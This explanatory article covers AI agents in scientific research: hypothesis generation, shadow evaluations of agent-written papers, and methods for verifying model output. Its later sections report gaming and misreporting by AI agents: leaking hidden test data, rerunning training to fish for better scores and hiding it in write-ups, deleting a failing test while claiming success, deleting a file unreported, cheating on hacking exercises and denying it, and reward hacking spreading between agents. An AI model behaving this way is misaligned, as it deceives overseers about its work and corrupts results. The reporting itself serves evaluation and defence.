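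Nineteen of the models answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Their hypotheses for the same paper tended to be similar, so asking several of them adds less variety than one might expect. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range of ideas and differed more from one another.

People seldom propose null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated, and every model proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues write in their abstract that no model does so spontaneously, which is a stronger claim than their detailed results support. The models probably propose so few because scientists publish far fewer negative results than positive ones, so the training data contains few of them. Much of what a laboratory knows about dead ends stays in notebooks and conversations that never reach the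 training data.

This gap could affect what scientists study. Bao and colleagues examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null results had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing is consistent with models steering researchers away from null results, but doesn't prove that they do. A group that wants null hypotheses should ask a model for them explicitly.

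The number of ideas a model can produce also depends heavily on the question. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) tested this with 155 open-ended questions, such as how to deliver gene-editing machinery into specific cell types. They kept asking a model for another idea until it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, averaged about 19 ideas per question without extended reasoning and 32 to 36 with it.

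The number of ideas varied more from question to question for stronger models, which produced long lists for some questions and very few ideas for others. These models were also strong in different subjects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and was weaker in fundamental physics, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and was weaker in nanoscience. Groups of five models working together produced more ideas than any single model.

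All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The score measures quantity, and an idea counted as coherent if another model scored it at least 15 out of 100. So pooling ideas from several models is a sensible way to get a longer list, but somebody still has to find the good ones.

### Choosing among the ideas

Bao and colleagues tested whether models could choose among the ideas. They gave three models the same instructions as the scientists and compared the ratings. The correlation never exceeded 0.35, so a model's ratings accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models gave most ideas similar, fairly favourable scores. When the researchers used these scores to predict which of two ideas a scientist had found more novel, the predictions were about as accurate as chance.

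Two other studies found much better agreement. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The scores from the three best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports written by AI systems. A model judge agreed with 68% of the experts' individual verdicts, more often than two experts agreed with each other, and matched the majority verdict on 8 of the 10 pairs.

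Both comparisons are small, and a full proposal or report gives a judge more information than a hypothesis does. The scientists in the larger survey also had an advantage over outside experts because they had worked on the puzzle that the ideas addressed. A model may therefore be able to give a second opinion on a written proposal, but there is less reason to trust it to judge a list of one-line ideas.

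Letting the same kind of model both write and select the ideas is riskier. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions written by models with questions based on those in real papers. Model judges preferred the models' questions, while human experts chose the paper-based questions far more often. The experts found many of the models' questions narrow or too close to the source material.

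Experts are also biased. The scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. An idea's perceived probability counted more than twice as much as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the models' ideas but did not rate the ideas lower in quality. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the ratings measure scientific taste and can't show which ideas were true.

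Models can learn some of that taste from data. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and in biology it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two ideas a scientist would find more novel. For a rough comparison, two conference reviewers agree 61% of the time on which of two papers is better.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the result. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, grade the agent's answer.

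They used two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how controllable they are. The other was about detecting when the input data for a model that makes predictions from tables has changed in character. The authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for experiments, and full web access. They could send drafts to a reviewing agent and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The authors graded the finished papers on a conference scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personas paper got 2 and the detector paper got 1.

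The work still had some value. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality but only 1 out of 4 for clarity. It included a small result that interested its grader. Training a model on harmful advice can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

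Before seeing the results, twelve of the study's co-authors predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate for a score of at least "weak accept" was 30%. Of the 11 who answered a question about engineering, 9 expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic. Like the consultants who worked with GPT-4, these specialists could not reliably predict where the agents would fail.

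Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires, responded uncreatively to flaws in their designs, failed to back out of dead ends, managed their time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions.

### Designing the study

The worst errors came early, when the agents decided what evidence to collect. Both tested their first hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and discarded those hypotheses when the results were negative.

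Such experiments are often underpowered, meaning they have too little data to reliably detect the effect being tested. With 20 measurements in each of two groups, for example, a standard test detects a true difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in three. Otherwise, the result is negative even though the hypothesis is right.

The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, so weak tests eliminated the best ideas first and left the agent with the least interesting one.

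The personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and settled on its approach after five hours. Earlier trials had led Kirgis and colleagues to expect this problem, so they barred the agents from starting to write for 48 hours. But they let another agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and the agents in both projects still committed to an approach too early.

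According to Newsroom America's summary of an account in MIT Technology Review, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In a second task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters less if METR's own researchers also rarely produce a usable design on their first attempt. Kinniment and colleagues, who carried out the tests, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure and are improving rapidly, so these failures may not last.

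### Running the experiments

The agents were much better at running experiments. They ran hundreds, used hundreds of hours of processor time and produced complete papers with code to reproduce every result. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the detector agent found the fault and fixed it. The researchers had to step in for only one technical problem, a bug in the scaffold.

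The logs contain no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates parts of the work, invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five cases.

Over several days, however, the agents stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit by a page, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the scaffold has to replace older text with summaries. Kirgis and colleagues think this summarizing weakened the instructions.

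### Responding to criticism

The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It also raised many of the same objections as the human graders, such as that the data was hand-picked. But it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight.

The agents usually responded by adding a caveat or narrowing a claim, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment or found a stronger test of the same idea. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved on to a narrower, duller one. The final papers stated their limitations openly but had little to report.

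The agents also gave too much weight to praise. One of the outside tools was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that verdict in their final reports, even though the other reviews were far more negative.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that their test can't establish whether models can already judge research and only need to act on their judgement. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. To find out, they would need to mix in some good papers and see whether the reviewing agent accepted them.

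### Knowing when to stop

The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within the first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left before its original deadline, but it never tried another approach and spent the rest of the project improving a paper about why the task was impossible. It could have started again with a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. It often used subagents for other work but rarely for this.

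The experiment's design may have encouraged this behaviour. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed, so a negative result was an obvious way to finish. Even so, a good researcher would probably have gone back to exploring while there was time.

Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made the opposite mistake and used up its credits in just over two days. It spent most of them trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper.

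### How far two papers can be trusted

The evidence comes from two questions and five runs, including two early trials. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Some of the study's lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers also released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public, so others can check their interpretation.

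These biases could easily explain a difference between a 3 and a 4, but they are a poor explanation for a 1 and a 2, because anyone can see the main faults. The papers broke the page limit and drew broad conclusions from a few hand-picked cases.

The choice of scaffold is a more serious concern. The main runs used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and a bug in it forced the detector agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent five times. Each time, the agent lost some of its memory of the project. The papers were about equally poor despite the difference in restarts. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's own scaffold and had most of the same failures, though that agent found a dataset with real changes instead of relying on artificial ones.

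Stronger models have come out since, and nobody has published the same test on them. More reasoning did help within the study. In early trials without it, Opus 4.8 produced papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the graders.

Conference reviewers have accepted some AI-written papers. One of three manuscripts from an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025, and the company Intology reported that a main conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. These successes are hard to interpret because a developer can submit many papers and report only those accepted. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

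### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a numerical score instead of a human grader, but the agent must still find its own idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked models that had never seen the paper to invent a training technique that would improve on a strong existing method. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one of the processors used to train AI.

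The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's technique achieves. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35%. But its technique slowed training considerably and seems to be copied from methods the model had already learned. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and counted only the changes that the task allowed, its score fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

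Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's models can do. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which is why they didn't use it for their own projects.

By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They no longer had to discover the technique, but they still didn't match the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the technique but gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper's text.

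Fable 5.1 had the right idea but still abandoned a technique that works, presumably because its own version failed. The detector agent may have done the same when it rejected six approaches in 14 hours. Both agents had to tell whether the idea or the test was bad, which requires judgement about the experiment as well as skill in running it.

InnovationEval covers only one invention, and Epoch chose it because it had succeeded. Many human researchers who set out to improve a training method also fail, and their attempts rarely become papers. A fairer comparison would give several people the same baseline, the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no access to the SDPO paper. Without that comparison, the scores show that the agents fell well short of a successful research team, but not how they compare with a typical one.

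### Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and Claude did this work under human supervision.

The estimate is compatible with the failures described above because it covers research and development as a whole, which consists mostly of tasks such as writing code, preparing data, running experiments and tuning a system to improve a known score. Agents are good at these tasks, so a model could lead a quarter of all such work without being able to take an open-ended question from idea to publishable paper. Supervision also matters, because the agents in the shadow evaluations had nobody to tell them on the first day that their dataset was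 too small.

The exact figure is hard to trust because models did the rating. In *IdeaScientist*, a Claude judge favoured research proposals from its own model family more than the judge used for the main results did. Rating finished work is a different task, but a similar bias could inflate Claude's share. If Anthropic rated work the same way in February and August, the bias would affect the level more than the trend, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss easily.

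METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the work Claude led and how much it only sped up.

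### Dividing a project

A research group can similarly hand over the parts that agents do well and keep for itself the kinds of decisions that ruined the two papers. For example, a hospital team that wants to know whether blood tests taken on admission can predict kidney failure could start by asking two or three reasoning models from different companies for hypotheses. These should include some null ones, such as that a popular marker doesn't improve predictions based on the patient's age. Two researchers could then rank the list separately. Since scientists tend to favour ideas like their own, it makes sense to keep at least one plausible idea that neither would have proposed.

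The researchers should decide for themselves what would settle the question, including how to define kidney failure, which patients to study and how large an improvement in prediction would matter to a doctor. They can ask a model to find earlier studies and suggest objections to the design. They should also set the minimum number of patients for any test, so that an agent can't discard a hypothesis after trying it on 20 records.

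Once the team has made these choices, much of the remaining work is the kind agents are good at. The team can ask an agent to clean the records, or to build the most accurate predictor it can from information available on admission. The team can then score each predictor on patients whose records the agent has never seen. If they instead asked the agent to "find out what causes kidney failure in our patients", it would have to make all the difficult decisions itself.

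Several short jobs work better than one long job, because agents lose track of instructions over several days. Each job can begin with the full instructions and end with a result that a person reviews. Where possible, a program should enforce the limits, because a rule that another agent can waive offers less protection. The program can reject a draft that is too long or block access to further data until a researcher approves.

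The first review should come early. In the shadow evaluations, the personas agent settled on its method after five hours, and the detector agent had rejected all its ideas after 14 hours. Researchers who waited until the sixth day to review the work would have found a nearly finished paper built on a bad choice. At an early review, the most useful thing to ask for is a list of what the agent has ruled out and how much data it based each decision on. The researchers can then send the agent back to any idea it dropped too soon.

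Suppose a project depends on four of these decisions. An agent that makes each one well 70% of the time will get all four right in only 24% of projects, while researchers who make each one well 90% of the time will get all four right in 66%. Keeping the four decisions might take the researchers a few hours of discussion, while the agent's work between them could take a person weeks.

Models can criticise drafts, but a person should sort the criticisms. The team can mark the one or two objections that would invalidate the main claim and tell the agent to address those first, with a new experiment rather than a caveat. If the objections still hold, the team can start a fresh agent on a different approach without showing it the failed draft.

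The researchers should also decide when the project ends. Releasing the budget in stages would have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from spending most of its credits before it began testing a promising solution at a larger scale. Staged funding also gives the researchers regular chances to check whether an agent that tries to stop has finished the work. The agent should be allowed to report that it found nothing, because otherwise it may present a failed search as a confident negative result.

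For other parts of a project, the team can ask whether two of its members would quickly agree that a result was right, and whether someone would notice a mistake before the next step relied on it. If both answers are yes, the part is a good one to delegate. Cleaning the hospital records would often qualify, because researchers can compare a sample with the originals. Deciding that a marker is not worth studying would not qualify, because nobody may ever look at that marker again.

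The boundary will move as models improve, and a group can test it with a small shadow evaluation. The group picks a question it has recently answered but not yet published, and gives an agent the question and the data without its notes or results. The people who did the original work then grade the agent's work. They should give separate grades for the choice of hypothesis, the design, the analysis and the decision to stop, because an agent that fails the whole project may still have done the analysis well enough to take it over next time.

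## Checking what a model returns

Any use of a model's results, including a shadow evaluation, depends on graders who can tell good work from bad. Suppose a model returns 10,000 candidate results, such as possible drug targets, and 100 of them are right. A careful reviewer passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The reviewer has then passed 95 right results and 495 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the passed results are right.

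In general, if a share *b* of the candidates is right, and a verifier passes a share *s* of the right ones and *f* of the wrong ones, then

share right after checking = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Share of wrong results the verifier passes | Wrong results left | Right results left | Share right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 95 | 16% |
| 1% | 99 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 95 | 91% |
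| 0.01% | 1 | 95 | 99% |

Accepting more of the right results barely raises the share of accepted results that are right. If a reviewer accepted all 100 right results but also 5% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the accepted results would be right. If the same reviewer checked the work of a colleague whose results are right half the time, that share would be 95%. Checking habits that work between colleagues can therefore fail with repeated sampling, where most attempts are wrong.

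If a second reviewer had the same error rates and judged independently, the share would rise from 16% to 78%. But the errors the first reviewer missed are likely to be the persuasive ones, so the second may miss most of them too. Two different kinds of check usually catch more errors than the same check done twice.

### Formal proof

A formal proof comes closest to the last row of the table. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The check is equally strict throughout the proof, and fluent writing can't hide a gap from it.

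The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to read that statement and decide whether it means what mathematicians intended. For example, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and van Doorn wrote the statement years before anyone had a Lean proof of it. The list includes 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, most of which van Doorn defined explicitly. If the statement had defined sporadic groups as "any simple group outside the other families", the theorem would have been trivially true, and Lean would have accepted a very short proof.

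Van Doorn's file also contains an axiom that makes every statement count as proved. It was a convenient way to write down theorems without their proofs, but it would also make Lean accept false theorems. A reader of a formal proof therefore needs to check the final statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms it depends on. These are usually a tiny part of the file, and Lean can list the axioms.

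Faithfulness is harder to check when the source is a set of old papers. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by Tsinghua University. The system has translated into Lean-style code four major theorems on the way to the classification. The team lists faithfulness to the source as one of its four main technical difficulties. The original papers contain conflicting definitions and leave out conditions stated earlier. When the system reaches a doubtful point, it stops and hands the question to a person.

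### Computation and hidden tests

Direct computation is almost as strong a check when a result includes the evidence needed to verify it. Anyone can substitute three points into the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the outcome doesn't depend on how the model found it. The hard part is turning a research question into one whose answer a program can check.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) needed a way to check answers to 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Many of the answers were formulas, which physicists can write in many equivalent ways. The researchers therefore supplied values for the quantities involved and asked for a number, because having a model judge whether two formulas matched would have added another source of error. For instance, one problem was about how axions, which are hypothetical particles, change into photons inside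 a solid. The researchers asked for the rate at two particular masses. They also supplied some values that the answer didn't need.

Two of the prompts left a convention unspecified, so more than one number was defensible, and Chandra and colleagues had to adjust the grading key. A matching number also doesn't prove that the derivation was sound. A group that plans to reuse the formula should test it at several sets of values, including extreme cases with known answers.

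The usual check for software and predictive models is a held-out test, which uses cases the agent has never seen. A pass shows only that the program works on similar cases, and only if the agent couldn't see the test cases. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, in one evaluation task, hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another task, the model extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

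METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Dropping the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

### Replication and experiment

Replication, which means repeating the work with a new random seed, sample or team, exposes results that were due to luck, but not mistakes built into the design. In Epoch AI's test of real work, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low and reported the resulting failures as a finding. Repeating the work with the same limit would have produced the same false finding.

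A laboratory experiment can expose errors that every computation shares, such as a wrong entry in a database, because it tests the claim against the world. A single experiment can still produce many false positives. Suppose a laboratory could test all 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are true effects, with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. It would find 80 true effects and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its positive results would be correct. Repeating the experiment independently on those 575 would leave 64 true effects and about 25 false ones, raising the share that are correct to 72%.

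Formal proof ranks above experiment here only because it lets fewer wrong results through. It can't replace experiments, since no proof can establish that a drug works.

### Expert and model reviewers

An expert reader can judge things no program can, such as whether the controls make sense or the question was worth asking. But experts tire, skim passages that look familiar and share the assumptions of their field. They are more useful when asked to check something specific, such as whether every patient in the analysis met the entry criteria, than when asked whether a long paper looks right.

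The same applies to model reviewers. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by writing the expected test answers into the program or editing the test file. Although models are usually weaker verifiers than held-out tests, a model judging the agents' work was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests added little.

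Judging whether a conclusion follows from the data is harder. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test of this in which researchers changed the data behind a question so that it no longer supported the original answer, or supported the opposite one. Agents running on Claude models averaged 95% ordinary accuracy but only 41% on a measure that also requires the answer to respond to the evidence. Model judges still rewarded answers that the new data contradicted. When the researchers hid the names of genes, the agents responded more to reversed evidence, which suggests that they could analyse the data but had relied on what they already knew about the genes.

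### Evidence that agents gather and ignore

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same fault in the steps agents take rather than in their answers. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. In one task, an agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a solution. It could add reagents, measure acidity, heat the sample or hold it in a flame, but it didn't have enough solution to try everything.

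The researchers then labelled each step in a sample of runs as proposing a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, judging, changing a belief or committing to an answer. Links between the steps showed which evidence the agent had used and for what.

| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
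| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, also did the labelling. This is less of a problem than it sounds because, in a sample of 25 runs, its labels agreed with human experts' labels 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time.

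The 68% is harder to interpret. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on routine procedures such as setting up a simulation. Yet the best agents came close to full marks on the guided versions of some of those procedures. Much of the evidence they ignored there was probably unimportant, and human chemists also take readings they never use. Agents ignored evidence less often, in 60% of runs, on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, but this probably did more harm. In two of those domains, even the best agent scored below 60% on the broadest version of the task.

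The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and the newest dates from September 2025. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* notes that agents built on dedicated reasoning models have not yet been given the test. The percentages therefore can't represent the models of late 2026. The newer agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made a different mistake with evidence, abandoning promising hypotheses after weak tests.

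Among the older models, the scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped on routine procedures, but on tasks such as the mystery solution, the agents improved only when they received almost the whole run. A laboratory that uses such a model can't count on a better prompt to make it weigh evidence properly, so a person has to look for results that contradict the conclusion.

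### Misleading write-ups

A write-up can mislead even when most of its sentences are true. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, where agents tried to invent a training method, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 struggled to improve their scores and then repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs looks like progress. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that repeating runs would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

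Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective. If a method has no effect and its scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. If each run has a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 40%. A reader who sees only the best run can't tell that it was lucky, but if the same method were run again, the gain would on average disappear.

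Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. GPT-6 Astra, tested later, searched the code it had received for "SDPO", the name of the technique it was partly rebuilding, but didn't mention the technique in its report. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this, if any, was deliberate. That hardly matters for checking the work, because the same steps catch both deliberate deception and confusion.

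Milder versions occur in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a test it couldn't fix and reported that it had converted the tests. At that rate, a group that runs 50 sessions a week would get about one such report a week, and nothing in the summary would distinguish it from an accurate one.

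### Guessing and cheating

Models differ greatly in how often they make up an answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The measure is how often a model guessed, instead of saying it didn't know, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of these questions at its highest effort setting. In October, the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

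The difference matters most to someone who has to check the answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first also gives wrong answers to 59% of the remaining questions instead of declining, so it returns about 84 answers, of which 28% are wrong. The second does this for only 4% of them, so it returns about 62 answers, of which 3% are wrong. The checker has about 24 errors to find in the first set and about 2 in the second.

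The models rank differently on cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, lists how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%, although it often guesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the other rates: 4.1% each for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

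The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the bottom two is clear.

A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, each of which ends when the agent finds a secret code. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Looking up a published solution, for instance, counted as cheating. Adding a list of forbidden behaviour to the prompt, with a warning that cheating would mean failure, reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the stricter prompts.

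Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### When the answer key is wrong

TheoPhysEval shows that an error can be in the experts' answer key rather than in the model's answer. World experts supplied its 50 problems, each of which a specialist could typically solve in about a day or less. For most problems, they adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers so that the new answer couldn't be looked up. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five models got 21.

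At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have made several more mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

Such cases become more common as models improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, independently of the model's errors. A model that is right 60% of the time will disagree with the key on about 46 questions and be right on only six of them, or 13%. A model that is right 98% of the time will disagree on about 12 and be right on roughly ten of them, or 83%, so most of its disagreements are due to errors in the key.

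However, checking only the disagreements misses mistakes that the expert and the model share, perhaps because both followed the same flawed paper. Checking a few matching answers at random would give an idea of how often this happens.

Strong models still needed checking. GPT-6 Astra failed three more problems without web search than with it, and it wrongly called two of those unsolvable. Opus 5.5 once used starting conditions from a relevant paper although the question specified different ones. Such an answer looks well sourced, and a reviewer who checks it against the paper instead of the question would accept it.

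### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

Published work can be wrong too, and models have begun to help find the errors. The clearest case is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, in which any two combine into a third and each can be undone. Simple groups don't break down into smaller factors. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling about 15,000 pages.

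Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But in 34 places, about once every 440 pages, they had to depart from the published record in a noteworthy way.

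The most serious problem was in a proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. The company worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem, which builds on a theory Solomon published in 1976. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain the alternative route and publish a list of errata in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

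The theorem therefore still held, but one of the arguments for it had been broken for 40 years. Specialists knew that the literature had problems. The classification they announced in 1983 had a gap that took 1,221 pages to fill and was not closed until 2004. Experts found that gap by reading the proofs but missed the one in Walter's paper.

The case is strong evidence that machine translation into a formal language exposes errors, because Lean rejects a step that lacks a condition a human reader would supply without noticing. It is weaker evidence that a model can find errors just by reading a paper, where nobody has to resolve each objection before going on and false alarms can accumulate along with the real errors. A group that asks a model to check a published analysis for mistakes should ask for something it can test, such as a specific input for which the claim fails.

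### A checking procedure

A research group can decide most of this before the model starts work. The hospital team studying kidney failure could write down and date its criteria for success. For example, a new predictor must identify at least ten more of every 100 patients who go on to develop kidney failure than the current method does, without more false alarms. The team should also write down how many predictors it may test and what result would end the project. Once the team has seen a promising result, it will be tempted to choose a test that the result passes.

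Next, the team separates exploration from confirmation. If the team has 10,000 patient records, the agent might explore 7,000 of them freely. It can drop outliers, try odd combinations and repeat runs, because nobody will treat the scores as findings. The other 3,000 stay on a computer the agent can't reach. When the agent has finished, a person runs the final version of the predictor on those records once.

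If the predictor fails, the team can't adjust it and try again on the same 3,000 patients, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. It needs new patients, such as next year's admissions. If the team tests five predictors, a simple correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by five and require each to pass at 1%.

The scaffold, rather than the agent, should record every run with its settings, data and score, including runs that crashed or produced nothing useful. The write-up should give the number of runs behind each figure, so that a person can check that number against the record. This check would have revealed Sol's missing reruns within a minute. The record also shows how much evidence the agent had when it rejected each idea.

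Other agents should see only an edited version of that record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could look at their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't. A group can still share honest failures, such as a marker that added nothing, but it should remove cheats entirely instead of labelling them as mistakes.

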